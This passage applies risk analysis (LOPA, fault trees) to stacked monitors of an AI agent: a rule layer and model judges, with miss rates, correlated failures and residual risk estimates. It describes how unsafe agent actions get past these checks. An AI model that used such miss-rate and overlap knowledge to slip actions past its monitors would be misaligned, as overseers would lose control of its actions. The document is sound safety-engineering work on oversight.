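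If Yang's actions stand in for the agent's own proposals, the rule layer reduces risk by a factor of 7.5, and Opus reduces it by a further factor of 10.7, measured on the actions that got past the rules. Together they reduce risk by a factor of 80, but the operator needs 100. At the upper confidence limit, the combined factor is only 39. An analyst who wants to credit two overlapping judges can treat them as a single layer with a PFD of 0.052, or a factor of 19, and still use LOPA.

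That shortcut works only for combinations that somebody has tested. To estimate the risk reduction from an untested combination, the operator has to use a fault tree instead of LOPA if two layers share a cause that adds more joint failures than chance would. By the earlier approximation, that happens when the beta factor is larger than the layers' miss rate. An ordinary event tree also requires independent layers, as Jahanian points out, so the shared cause needs its own branch.

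Yang gives no joint result for the rule layer, Haiku and Opus, so a stack of those three serves as the example. Multiplying their separate miss rates predicts 0.07 executed actions a year, or fewer than 1 miss in 560. That is too low for Yang's test, where 2 actions got past all three layers and the two other judges.

A fault tree can represent the judges' overlap as a shared cause that defeats both on 4.8 per cent of actions, with each judge independently missing 6 per cent of the rest. If the rule layer fails independently of both judges, the tree predicts about 4 misses in 560, or 0.35 executed actions a year. Yang's counts put the true number of misses between 2 and 7. The upper limit is the number of actions that both the rules and Opus missed, since adding Haiku can't increase it. On the best estimate, the stack meets the target if all three layers missed 5 actions or fewer, which the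 operator can check by counting them.

An analyst can't calculate a judge's risk reduction when it runs on the same model as the agent and nobody has tested it on the agent's own mistakes. The fault tree needs the probability that one misunderstanding causes both the agent's proposal and the judge's approval, and without that test the analyst would have to guess. Until the operator has run the test, the analyst should set the judge's probability of failure on demand to 1.
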